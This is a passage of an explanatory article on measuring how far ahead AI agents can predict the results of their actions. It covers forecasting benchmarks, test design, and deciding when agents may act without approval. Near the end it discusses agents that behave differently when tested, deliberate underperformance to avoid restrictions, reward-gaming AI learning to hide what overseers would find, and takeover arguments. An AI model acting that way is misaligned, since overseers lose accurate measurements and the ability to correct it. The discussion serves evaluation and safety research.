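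How far ahead a probe can predict also depends on how much of the sequence the model has already written. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, write sequences of 60 guesses at people's heights. In general, the hidden states predicted guesses much less well the further ahead they were. At a fixed distance of eight tokens, however, they explained more of the variation as the sequence went on, rising to nearly 80% for one model and close to 100% for the other. Yan and colleagues suggest that early plans shift and then settle as the model's own text fills the prompt. But the models always wrote the most likely next token, so they may also have fallen into repetitive patterns that are easy to predict.

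If a probe can read a future token from a hidden state, the state contains information that correlates with that token. The model may have planned the token, but the text so far may also make it likely, or the probe itself may have learned to work it out. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues designed their measure to keep the probe from working out the token itself, and they caution against reading the measure as a direct measure of planning. Even a real plan may not affect what the model does. To show that a plan has an effect, a tester would have to change the relevant part of the hidden state and see whether the model's choice changes, much as deleting paragraphs tests the written reasoning. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the model may store the information in a form that the probe can't read.

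### Testing agents whose reasoning is hidden

The search-tree study covers only four-in-a-row, and the models whose traces it analysed date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may make better use of their deeper lines of play, particularly if their training rewarded it. Four-in-a-row players also have ways to judge a position at a glance, so deep search may be less useful there than in a database migration. The method doesn't work on systems whose developers publish only summaries of the reasoning, which include many of the strongest.

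Testers can still study those systems using the method from the human experiments, which requires only the agent's choices. They can write decisions in which the best option depends on whether the agent looks one, three or five steps ahead. In the shop's migration, for example, deleting the old table might look best one step ahead because it frees space. Renaming it might look best three steps ahead because the website keeps working, and copying the 12 missing orders first might look best five steps ahead, when the accountant runs the monthly report. Over many such decisions, the options the agent picks indicate how far ahead consequences still affect its choices.

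In separate runs, the tester can ask the same agent to predict what will happen after each option. An agent that correctly predicts the failed report but still deletes the table has foresight that it doesn't use. If an agent makes the right choice but can't predict the failure, it may be following a habit, such as always choosing the most cautious option. To detect this, the tester should include some decisions in which the cautious option leads to a worse result.

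## Measuring prediction over days and months in the real world

A tester can run a command on a saved copy of the shop's database to see what it will do to the orders table, but can't copy the real world to see how many customers will still be buying in three months. Instead, the tester has to record a prediction, wait for the outcome and then score it. Researchers do this with forecasting questions, where the forecaster gives the probability that a clearly defined event will happen by a certain date. A question *resolves* when the outcome settles it.

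### From forecast scores to a horizon

To find a horizon in calendar time, a tester asks the same questions at several distances before they resolve, such as 180, 30 and 7 days. The usual score is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

$$BS(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(p_i(\ell) - o_i\big)^2$$

Here $p_i(\ell)$ is the probability the system assigns to question $i$ when the question has $\ell$ days left, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

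The tester then compares this score with that of a forecaster who knows only the base rate $b$, the share of such questions that end in "yes". Always answering $b$ scores $b(1-b)$ on average, so the skill at distance $\ell$ is

$$\text{skill}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{BS(\ell)}{b(1-b)}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of the questions end in "yes". Always answering 30% gives an error of 0.49 on those questions and 0.09 on the rest, which averages 0.21. A model has these scores:

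| Days before resolution | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| 30 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 180 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With a skill threshold of 0.1, the horizon is 30 days among the distances tested, but skill could cross the threshold anywhere between 30 and 180 days. Linear interpolation between the two measurements puts the crossing at about 139 days, and interpolation on the logarithm of distance puts it at about 110 days.

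Real models can have skill close to that threshold. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, gave six models 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on events. The models saw only the question, with no news or prices. On questions that resolved from 30 June 2025 onwards, four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, while the base rate scored about 0.216, which gives those models a skill of 0.11 to 0.15. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than the base rate. The study doesn't separate the questions by how far ahead the models had to predict, so it doesn't give a horizon.

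The base rate has to come from the questions being scored. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of 3,427 Polymarket questions, 83% of which ended in "no". Always giving the base rate would earn a Brier score of 0.14 on this pool and 0.25 on the balanced set that the researchers drew from it. A Brier score of 0.18 therefore means a skill of 0.28 on the balanced set and about −0.29 on the full pool.

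### Questions that get easier or harder with distance

The mix of topics also has to stay the same at every forecasting distance, like the starting points in the robot study. In Li and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 on geopolitics and 0.205 on sports. That gap is wider than the gap between 7 and 180 days in the invented example, although the geopolitics score comes from only 34 questions.

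Testers can vary how far ahead an agent predicts by keeping the outcome date fixed and changing the date of the forecast. For example, they might ask in June, and again in November, whether the shop will have more than 1,000 customers on 1 December. The base rate is then the same at every distance.

Alternatively, they can make all the forecasts on one day and vary how far ahead they look, by asking whether the shop will lose its main supplier within 7, 30 or 180 days. The base rate then changes with distance: if the risk is 1% a week, it is about 4% over 30 days and 23% over 180. The Brier score of a forecaster who knows only these base rates would rise from 0.01 at 7 days to 0.18 at 180 without the forecaster getting any worse, so each distance needs its own reference score.

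A question with a fixed outcome date usually gets easier as the date approaches, because events have already settled much of the answer. Market prices reflect those events, unlike base rates. Comparing a model's forecast with the market price at the same moment shows whether the model was more accurate than traders that far ahead of the outcome.

### Results by lead time

The clearest recent comparison of this kind comes from Prophet Arena, a benchmark that uses questions from the prediction market Kalshi. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns et al., 2025) tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025, collecting forecasts at several times before each event. Both the models and the market generally became more accurate as resolution approached. Several leading models beat the market long before resolution but lost to it shortly before. Yang and colleagues attribute the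 market's late advantage to traders reacting faster to breaking news.

The early lead is weak evidence that models can predict further ahead than traders. Prophet Arena showed the models the current market price along with recent news, so a model could start from the traders' estimate and adjust it. Overall, GPT-5 scored 0.184 and the market 0.187, a difference smaller than the 0.006 margin of error on each score. Betting a dollar at a time on GPT-5's forecasts would have returned about 94 cents per bet. Sports made up 76% of the events, so the pattern may not hold for politics or business.

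*ForecastBench* (2024) introduced a benchmark that collects forecasts made on the same day for up to eight distances into the future. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, was less accurate than *superforecasters* (people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments) at 7, 30 and 180 days, but more accurate at 90. The 90-day result may be due to chance or to the particular questions, since there is no obvious reason for a model to be better only at that distance.

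Models have since improved considerably. In July 2026, several systems, including ones from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Each system has only one overall result, so the comparison doesn't show whether the models match superforecasters as well at 180 days as they do at 7.

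The human forecasts in the comparison are also out of date, because the superforecasters made them in 2024 and the AI systems now answer different questions. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of the questions, but acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. This is the main objection in Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result. *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark's code, reports that the superforecasters' score on market questions comes from only 57 resolved questions, yet counts as much as their score on 521 questions generated from databases. The institute planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

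*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, May 2026) is a harder test with no list of possible answers. Agents read real news in the order it appeared and forecast 330 events that resolved between January and March 2026, and they could revise their forecasts each day. The best agent, GPT 5.5, got 25% of the answers right, and several others had negative skill.

FutureSim measures skill relative to giving no answer rather than to a base rate. An agent that names one answer with probability $p$ scores $1-(1-p)^2$ if the answer is right and $-p^2$ if it is wrong. An agent that is right a quarter of the time therefore averages 0.06 if it states 25% confidence, zero at 50%, and a negative score above 50%. Negative skill can thus come from overconfidence as well as from poor guesses. Even GPT 5.5 put at least 50% on its leading answer in 27% of the cases where that answer was wrong.

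All the agents became more accurate as the simulation went on, but the published curves plot accuracy against the simulated date rather than the time left until each question resolved. On the first day, some questions were 8 days from resolving and others were 94. A tester could regroup the forecasts from the same runs by days remaining to find a prediction horizon.

*WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) groups its results by how far ahead each prediction was made, but measures that distance as a share of the time the question was open. Three models with access to dated news were right about 62–65% of the time in the first third of that period and 77–80% one day before resolution. A third of the period might be three days for one question and three months for another, so these results can't be converted into a horizon in days.

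### Leaked answers

A live test of six-month forecasts takes at least six months, and by then newer models have usually replaced the ones tested. Researchers therefore ask models to forecast past events as if the outcome were still unknown. Ye and colleagues point out that the answer can leak, either because an agent with a search tool finds an article written after the event or because the model learned the outcome in training.

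To stop the first leak, Ye and colleagues use a frozen archive of about 18 million Reddit posts and comments and hide everything written after a chosen date. A tester can repeat the same question with the archive cut off 180, 30 and 7 days before the question resolves. In the main experiment, the cutoff was one day before each market closed, and access to the archive improved the Brier scores of eight of nine models. But the researchers chose questions for which the archive held strong evidence, so it would probably help less on an ordinary set of questions.

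The archive can't remove what a model learned in training, so the tester also has to use questions whose outcomes, and preferably the events leading up to them, came after the model's training data ended. In *WorldReasoner*, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of questions correctly without search. After Chi and colleagues removed questions that had opened before its training data ended, its accuracy fell to 52.7%. The remaining questions may also have been harder, so knowledge from training may not account for the whole drop.

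Li and colleagues used the same boundary date for all four Claude models, but by their own list of training dates, only Opus 4.1's training data ended before it. The other three models' training data could have included some of the outcomes. Opus 4.1 still had the best score of the four, so leaked outcomes probably don't explain the models' advantage over the base rate.

Leaks especially distort measurements of the prediction horizon because they help long-range forecasts most. Suppose an article published 20 days before a question resolves reveals most of the answer. A 7-day forecast may legitimately use it. But if the article leaks into the 180-day forecast, that forecast becomes about as good as a 20-day one, and accuracy appears to fall less with lead time than it really does.

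Live tournaments avoid the problem because they use questions that have not yet been resolved. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming models had beaten superforecasters relied on resolved questions. In live contests held each quarter from mid-2024 to mid-2025, a team of professional forecasters outscored a team of the best bots all four times, although one of the differences could have been due to chance. These results predate the systems that now lead *ForecastBench*.

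### Human forecasts over decades

People have made forecasts much further ahead than any AI benchmark covers. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about events 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Forecasters gave the probability that each country on a list would declare itself a nuclear power within those periods. In 1997, they also gave the probability that certain borders would change.

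The questions asked whether something would happen *within* each period, so the base rate rose with distance. The table combines the nuclear questions from both years. The reference score is the score a forecaster would get by always giving the base rate for each distance.

| Distance | Questions ending in "yes" | Reference score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 of 42 | 0.023 |
| 10 years | 4 of 42 | 0.086 |
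| 25 years | 5 of 42 | 0.105 |

Forecasters' average error on these questions rose by about 0.002 a year, or 0.04 between 5 and 25 years. The base rate's error rose by twice as much, so the increase does not show that forecasters' skill declined. Specialists in nuclear proliferation beat the base rate by wide margins at 10 and 25 years, even though it was calculated from frequencies that nobody could have known in advance. Across the three distances, the specialists' average Brier score was 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters. Measured against a single base rate for all three distances, the specialists' skill was about 0.56 and the other forecasters' was about 0.25.

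Borders were harder to predict, with error growing 2.5 times as fast as on the nuclear questions. Specialists did no better than anyone else, with skill of about 0.24 compared with 0.28 for the others. Tetlock and colleagues also recall that in the larger project these forecasts come from, experts struggled to beat base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic conditions, even when forecasting only a few years ahead. A forecaster's horizon can therefore be decades longer for one subject than for another.

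Slow-changing outcomes make long forecasts look better than they are. Someone who gave every country a zero chance of going nuclear within 25 years would have had a Brier score of 0.12. That is much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, but worse than the score for forecasting the base rate for every country. In the study, 65% of judgments were zero, partly because the forecasters could answer only in steps of 10%. Adding 42 countries like Iceland, and giving each a zero chance, would halve the average error while barely changing the skill.

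The researchers chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance of success. They studied only 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997. The five nuclear "yes" answers came from only three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea, so a 25-year horizon for nuclear proliferation is plausible but uncertain. Only one "yes" came at five years, which is hardly enough to show whether skill passes a threshold there.

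Most old forecasts are even harder to use. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* explains that many were too vague to score, and that people may have stopped collecting the data needed to check the others. Testers who write a ten-year question should name the source they will use to settle it, and a backup in case that source disappears.

### Predicting events and predicting effects

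An AI agent needs to know what will happen if it acts, but almost all of these questions are about elections, prices and wars that the forecaster can't influence. Goel and colleagues chose such events deliberately, so that an agent's forecasts couldn't change them and the replay would still match what happened. A good record on these questions doesn't show that an agent can foresee the results of its own actions.

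*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes somewhat closer by having models make decisions. In its 500 tasks, models choose, for example, which line of AI research a team should pursue, using only papers published before a certain date. Most tasks compare the answer with what the field did three or six months later. Research agents tied their answers to evidence more closely than a simpler system that only retrieved papers. But their answers matched later developments only modestly better than those of plain language models, and the gain depended on the type of task. Even a perfect match would show only that the field moved in that direction, not that the team's own project would have succeeded.

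A *conditional question* includes the action, as in "If the shop offers a customer a discount, will that customer renew within 90 days?" The tester scores the forecast only if the condition comes true. Such questions are easy to write, but a correct answer can still be a poor basis for choosing an action.

Suppose that half of the shop's customers are likely to leave. A discount raises their renewal rate from 50% to 60%, and raises the rate among loyal customers from 80% to 90%. If the staff give discounts only to customers who seem likely to leave, 60% of those with a discount renew, compared with 80% of those without. An agent that predicts those last two rates exactly has answered the conditional questions perfectly, but might wrongly conclude that discounts drive customers away.

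The effect of the discount is instead

$$\tau = P(\text{renew} \mid do(\text{discount})) - P(\text{renew} \mid do(\text{no discount}))$$

where $do$ means that someone sets the action regardless of who the customer is. In the example, that is 75% minus 65%, or a gain of 10 percentage points.

Choosing the action at random reveals this difference, because chance gives both groups about the same mix of customers. A tester could measure an agent's horizon for the effects of its own actions as follows:

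1. The agent lists two options that its owner would accept, and predicts the outcome of each after 7, 30 and 90 days.
2. A random draw decides which option the agent carries out.
3. The tester records the outcome at each distance and scores the prediction for that option.
4. After many such decisions, the tester compares the predicted effect with the real difference between the groups at each distance.

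The last step is necessary because the Brier score changes very little when an agent predicts an effect wrongly. In the discount example, an agent that gives the true probability for each group scores 0.2075 on average. An agent that predicts 70% for everyone, which implies the discount has no effect, scores 0.21. Even an agent that gets the effect backwards, predicting 65% with the discount and 75% without, scores 0.2175.

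Measuring effects also takes more data. With 200 customers in each group, the margin of error on the 10-point gain is about nine points, and with 2,000 it is about three. Random assignment works for reminders, prices and page layouts, which an agent can try many times at little risk. It doesn't work for a decision that a company makes only once, and it is too risky for actions that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

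Published randomised trials are a cheaper source of outcomes. A tester can describe a trial that finished after a model's training data ended, ask the model to predict the effect, and compare the prediction with the published result. Trials that measured the same outcome after one, three and twelve months would also show how accuracy changes as the model predicts further ahead.

The best direct evidence so far, from *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026), is discouraging. The paper compared language models' estimates of treatment effects with those from real social science experiments. The accuracy of the estimates was only weakly related to how closely the models' simulated answers resembled real people's, and choosing models or prompts for realistic answers sometimes made the estimates worse. The same pattern appeared in two further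 experiments with 20,785 participants, one covering 12 countries and the other 27.

The mismatch was larger for behaviour than for attitudes. In the models' answers, whatever changed people's attitudes seemed to change their behaviour in the same way. That matters for agents, because many of their actions succeed only if people pay, reply or come back. Li and Ji tested only simulated survey answers, but their result is a good reason not to treat success at simulating them as evidence of success at forecasting events.

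Language models can still help with trials without replacing them. *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (2025) describes a method that uses a model's predictions to make a trial's estimated effect more precise. The method is designed to keep any bias in the predictions out of that estimate.

### Harms that only sound likely

Some consequences are too slow, rare or dangerous to test at random. In *Beyond Reactive Safety*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models foresee such consequences. They built 100 requests, in areas such as education, work and relationships, that look harmless but could lead to harm if someone followed the model's advice.

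Their system uses a language model to predict events that could follow from a piece of advice, then events that could follow from each of those, and so on. The model labels every event with a likelihood and a severity of low, medium or high, and with a timescale of days, months or years. It then describes how the most serious events would affect particular groups of people, and the model that gave the advice revises it. Sun and colleagues report that recognition of the harmful requests improved by more than 20%. On three existing sets of safety tests, GPT-4o, used as the judge, rated the revised advice above that of the strongest competing method in over 70% of cases on average.

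No one waited to see whether any of the harms happened. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the requests, and a language model drafted possible consequences for each. People then checked whether the reasoning led to a harm that made sense to them, and used the drafts to help assign the final labels. A system can therefore score well by producing the same plausible stories as the model that wrote the drafts. The labels also don't show how often a harm would occur, so a system could get full marks while treating a one-in-three risk and a one-in-3,000 risk alike, even though the two may call for different actions.

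Plausible chains of events can also be wrong at any link. The researchers classified the errors in their system's predictions and found that 71.6% were causal, meaning that one event would not lead to the next. This is a share of the errors, so it doesn't show how often the chains failed.

Sun and colleagues checked one case against history. They described Volkswagen's plan to cheat on emissions tests without naming the company or the year, and the system predicted investigations and public outrage. But the scandal broke in 2015, and the model's training data almost certainly covered it. The model could have recognized the case without those details, so this is another possible leak.

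The 100 requests are still a useful source of questions. A tester could turn each predicted harm into a question with a deadline and a source for the answer, such as whether a school that adopts a certain attendance rule will record more complaints within 90 days. If several schools are willing to adopt the rule, the tester could randomly choose which ones adopt it first, and the complaints at the others would show what happens without it.

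## Estimating, reporting and using the result

Tests of commands, robot movements and real-world events all produce a score for each distance tested. The prediction horizon ends at the first distance where reliability falls below the threshold, so a score that is low by chance can make the measured horizon too short. Suppose the threshold is 90% and a model's true reliability is 91% at three of the tested distances. With 385 independent test items at each distance, the model has about a 25% chance of scoring below 90% at each one, and a 57% chance of doing so at least once across the three.

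### Fitting a curve that cannot rise

One remedy is to fit a curve that never rises with distance. Whenever a longer distance has a higher score than a shorter one, the tester replaces both scores with their average, and repeats this until no such pairs remain. For example, a chance dip to 89% followed by 92% becomes 90.5% at both distances.

Averaging away a rise in the score at longer horizons is only safe when the rise is small enough to be noise. The program that predicted an office server's load well at 24 hours and badly at 12 had a real weakness at 12 hours, and averaging would hide it, so testers should publish the raw scores too. A score that requires every earlier prediction to be right can't rise with the horizon on a fixed set of items, so it doesn't need the correction.

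In a hypothetical test, an agent maintains databases for online shops. The tester saves each of 40 databases at ten points and asks the agent what the database will contain after the next 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 commands. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions.

| Commands ahead | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 99 | 98 | 96 | 97 | 86 | 70 |
| Fitted curve | 99 | 98 | 96.5 | 96.5 | 86 | 70 |

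The fitted curve crosses 90% between 8 and 16 commands. Linear interpolation puts the crossing just below 13 commands, and interpolation on the logarithm of distance puts it just above 12. Both round down to a prediction horizon of 12 commands.

If the agent still scored 93% at 32 commands, the tester could report only "at least 32". METR has had a similar problem with time horizons. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left little evidence for an upper limit.

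### How many items a test needs

The number of independent items needed to estimate a reliability $p$ to within a margin $m$, with 95% confidence, is approximately

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{m^2}$$

For a reliability of 90% and a margin of three percentage points, this gives $1.96^2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 / 0.03^2$, or about 385 items at each distance. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. Strict thresholds need narrower margins, and estimating a reliability of 99% to within half a percentage point takes 1,522 items. The same saved starting points can be used at every distance, so testing six distances doesn't require six times as many databases.

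Items from the same database are not independent, because an agent that misunderstands one table will probably get several items wrong. If each database supplies $k$ items and the correlation between their results is $\rho$, then $n$ items are worth only

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With ten items per database and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 items in the example are worth 143. The margin at 90% reliability is then almost five points instead of three.

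To get an interval for the horizon, the tester draws 40 databases at random from the original 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten items from each. The tester then refits the curve and reads off the horizon, repeating the whole process, including the draw, a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Suppose it runs from 9 to 17 commands. Resampling the 400 items one by one would give a narrower interval, perhaps 10 to 15, and make the estimate look more precise than it is. For the same reason, when Nguyen and Fithian compare ways of fitting the curve to METR's 228 tasks, they compute intervals from the 79 task families rather than from single tasks.

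Repeating an item adds less information than testing a new one. In METR's data, when a model ran the same task several times, the runs all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that the figure would have been about 60% if the runs were independent. Testers should also fix the number of repeats in advance, because Zhao shows that rerunning long, hard tasks more often than others can bias an analysis of repeated runs.

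A report should state whether a score is an average over repeated runs or requires every run to succeed. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which the 50% time horizon for four successes out of four was, on average, 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for a single run. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard and runs were independent, the four-out-of-four horizon would be about eight times shorter, given the steepness in the earlier worked example. The observed difference is smaller, which again shows that success depends heavily on the particular task.

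### A complete report

For the invented shop agent, the report could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | Maintaining online shops' order databases, with no other program writing to them |
| What the agent predicts | Which tables will exist, and how many rows each will have |
| Unit | Commands |
| Open or closed loop | Open: the agent sees no output after the saved point |
| Threshold | 90%, because acting on a wrong prediction costs nine times what a right one gains |
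| Reference | A prediction that nothing changes is right 52% of the time at one command and 14% at 16 |
| Test set | 400 saved points in 40 databases, all created after the model's training data ended |
| Prediction horizon without tools | 12 commands (95% interval: 9 to 17) |
| Prediction horizon with a scratch copy | At least 32 commands (99% right at 32) |
| Use of predictions | In 83% of test decisions, the agent chose the option that its own predictions favoured |
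| Time horizon, same domain, closed loop, with a command line | 4 hours at 50% success (2 to 9 hours); 45 minutes at 80% |

Suppose a four-hour task typically takes this agent 150 commands. The agent can complete half of such tasks even though it can reliably predict only 12 commands ahead, because it reads the output of each command. Anyone who saw only the time horizon could easily overestimate how well the agent would handle a command it can't undo.

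No developer or evaluation institute appears to publish a prediction horizon for an AI agent yet, although one may exist under another name. In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen and colleagues use "autonomy time" to mean METR's measure of task length rather than a prediction horizon. METR has also introduced an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a human and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and about $3,300 on a contest to train a small language model quickly.

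*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) is more closely related. It asked agents to predict how long they would take, which they tended to overestimate, and to work for a requested time. On the second task, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 typically missed the target by a factor of 2.9, compared with 1.2 for GPT-6 Astra. However, both tasks concern the agent's own running time, and an agent could judge that perfectly without foreseeing the effects of its work.

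### What can spoil the number

A model may have seen the test environment in training. If it has memorized how a public practice database responds to a well-known series of commands, it can reproduce the outcome without predicting it. To check for this, the tester can rename the tables, change the row counts and remove a few records, then compare the prediction horizons on the original and altered databases. A much shorter horizon on the altered copies suggests memorization, particularly if people find the copies no harder.

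An average over domains may not describe any of them accurately. If an agent predicts tables eight steps ahead correctly 99% of the time and customers' replies 81% of the time, an even mix of the two scores 90% and passes. The agent's owner might then trust it with customers because of its record with tables. Time horizons can mislead in the same way. According to Naam, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle inside the company at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.

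Developers can also tune a model to the test. A model trained to predict 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 commands ahead might do worse at 11 or 23, so testers should keep some distances secret. They should set the threshold and scoring rule before seeing results, because lowering the threshold from 90% to 85% in the example would lengthen the horizon from 12 commands to 16.

An agent that recognizes a test might predict more carefully than it does at work because it expects a score, and the test would then overestimate its horizon. The best comparison is with ordinary work, where the tester can have the agent log a prediction before some of its real commands and check whether its accuracy at each distance matches the test.

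Deliberate underperformance is harder to rule out. An agent might predict badly on purpose if a long horizon would bring tighter restrictions. One sign would be that its choices don't match its predictions. For example, it might claim not to foresee the failed monthly report but avoid it whenever the choice counts. A cautious habit could produce the same pattern, so the tester has to rule that out first. Another check is to train a copy of the model briefly on correct predictions from other databases. If the copy's horizon gets much longer after a handful of examples, the original could probably have predicted better than it did. Neither check is conclusive, and a sufficiently capable agent might pass both.

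### Reading the two horizons together

Time horizons are measured in hours of human labour and prediction horizons in commands ahead. These units have no common scale, so "long" and "short" have to be relative to the work. A time horizon is long if it exceeds the length of the tasks the owner wants done, and a prediction horizon is long if it exceeds the lookahead those tasks require.

| Time horizon | Prediction horizon | Likely explanation | Suitable work |
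|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Long | The agent can do the work and foresee its effects | Long independent tasks, if its predictions guide its choices |
| Long | Short | The agent relies on feedback and second attempts | Long tasks in which mistakes appear quickly and cost little |
| Short | Long | The agent sees what will happen but can't carry out the work | Reviewing plans and warning of consequences |
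| Short | Short | The agent can neither do the work nor foresee its effects | Short tasks that somebody checks |

The second row probably describes many current agents, and it is the easiest to misread. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that, according to METR, very few of its tasks penalize mistakes. A long time horizon on METR's tasks therefore gives little information about work in which a single mistake can't be undone.

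A tester can check these explanations by supplying what the agent seems to lack. An agent in the second row should do much better on unforgiving tasks when it receives accurate predictions of each option's outcome. If it doesn't, it may be ignoring the predictions, like the agents that had an exact simulator and gained nothing from it. An agent in the third row should improve with better tools or a clearer view of the screen.

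### When to let an agent act alone

The two horizons suggest that a deployed agent can be allowed to act without approval when a decision's required lookahead is within the agent's prediction horizon, measured at a threshold that suits the stakes. The owner should use the lower end of the interval, which is nine commands for the shop agent. Mittal similarly advises companies to measure reliability on their own tasks and to budget below the estimate.

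| Decision | Required lookahead | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Add an empty column | 2 commands | The agent acts alone |
| Rebuild a damaged index | 6 commands | The agent acts alone |
| Change the format of order numbers | 11 commands | The agent rehearses on a copy first |
| Delete the old orders table | 25 commands, when the monthly report runs | The agent renames the table and keeps it, or a person approves the deletion |

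Each precaution works differently. Rehearsing on a copy lengthens the prediction horizon to at least 32 commands. Renaming the table reduces how far ahead the agent must predict, because the agent can restore the old name if the report fails. At a checkpoint, the agent stops to compare its prediction with the real state. This prevents errors from accumulating, but it helps only if the agent can still repair the damage at that point. Human review helps only if the reviewer can predict further ahead than the agent.

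Review also takes time. At eight commands, 3.5% of the shop agent's predictions are wrong, and the harm from a wrong prediction is nine times the benefit of a right one, so the expected harm per prediction is about a third of that benefit. At 16 commands, it is 1.26 times the benefit. A reliable review that takes time worth half the benefit is therefore worth doing at 16 commands but not at eight.

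Someone has to know the required lookahead, and the agent may be a poor judge of it. An agent that can't predict reliably more than nine commands ahead may not notice that a deletion matters 25 commands later. It is safer for people to list the kinds of action with distant effects, such as deletions, payments and messages, and to treat unfamiliar actions as beyond the horizon. This need not be much work. In the Alex Turner run that Wang and colleagues describe, a person who approved only the actions with outside effects would have been interrupted twice.

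The rule also applies to one decision at a time. If each prediction has a 96.5% chance of being right, an agent that makes 20 independent decisions has a 49% chance of getting every prediction right. Owners can limit how many decisions the agent makes without review, as well as how far ahead it predicts for each one.

A time horizon can't replace this rule because it doesn't show how long an agent can safely remain unattended, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) stresses. If the owner wants a limit in hours, a separate program should enforce it. With the typical error that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found for Fable 5.1, an agent asked to work for two hours could stop after about 40 minutes or run for almost six hours.

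### Whether long foresight makes AI more dangerous

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, separates two ways an agent could cause a disaster. It might mispredict the results of its actions, or it might pursue a goal its designers specified badly. A longer prediction horizon reduces the first danger but could increase the second, because an agent with a harmful goal can pursue that goal more effectively if it foresees how people will respond.

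The size of that advantage is in dispute. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*, Barak and Edelman consider the fear that an AI with long-term goals could take control from humanity. They accept that such an AI may one day exist, but argue that it would have to defeat people who have powerful AI systems of their own, including systems that only do short, checkable jobs such as writing software or designing a bridge. By their argument, a takeover would require AIs with long-term goals to be far more powerful than people equipped with short-term AI.

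Barak and Edelman doubt this mainly because extra intelligence stops improving predictions beyond a certain range. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple one by a wide margin at short range, but uncertainty grows further ahead until neither can beat a simple baseline. They expect business and politics to resemble the weather in this way. An AI engineer would then be much more valuable than an AI chief executive whose strategy nobody could check until years later.

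Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish data on men's scores in army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above. They argue that if processing information were the key to long-range leadership, companies would choose leaders from the top 0.1%.

This is the weakest part of the case. Critics have replied that these executives are still well above average, that experience and other abilities matter too, and that companies don't always pick the best candidate. High pay might suggest that small differences in executives' ability are worth a lot. The data also cover a narrow range of human ability, so they can't show what would happen far outside it.

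The argument from unpredictability is stronger, but it limits the advantage without removing it. In the earlier example of a chaotic system, making the errors ten times smaller extended the horizon only from 8.4 days to 13, but a competitor who can predict 4.6 days further than everyone else may still win. A commenter on the essay made the related point that its argument fails if an AI can find even one long-range strategy that gives it a significant advantage.

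Other critics accept that AI may be no better than people at long-range planning but argue that it could still be dangerous. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code by rewarding good results. The AI learns to fake the measurements, and when the company discovers this weeks later, it trains the AI to stop. The AI may learn to be honest, or it may learn to avoid anything the company would eventually discover. In the second case, it has a reason to care about the distant future, although the company wanted only good code. An AI that already had a long-term goal might also perform well in training so that the training wouldn't change that goal.

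Defenders of the essay answer that such tampering would cause visible failures before it became dangerous, and that companies would respond because the failures would hurt them. On the forum LessWrong, benedelman, one of the essay's two authors, adds that coordination and deterrence could restrain an AI with bad goals, as long as it isn't much more capable than its human-run adversaries. Critics are less confident, because people may depend on other AI systems for defence, and those could have the same faults.

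Measuring prediction horizons could help settle only part of this dispute, because it wouldn't show what goals an AI has. Testers could measure how the gap in skill between stronger and weaker models changes as they predict further ahead. If the gap shrinks towards zero for predictions months ahead, that would support Barak and Edelman, and if it persists, that would count against them. The few existing results on this don't settle the question. In Prophet Arena, several leading models beat the market only well before an event, but they could see the market's price.

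### Regulating agents by how far they can plan

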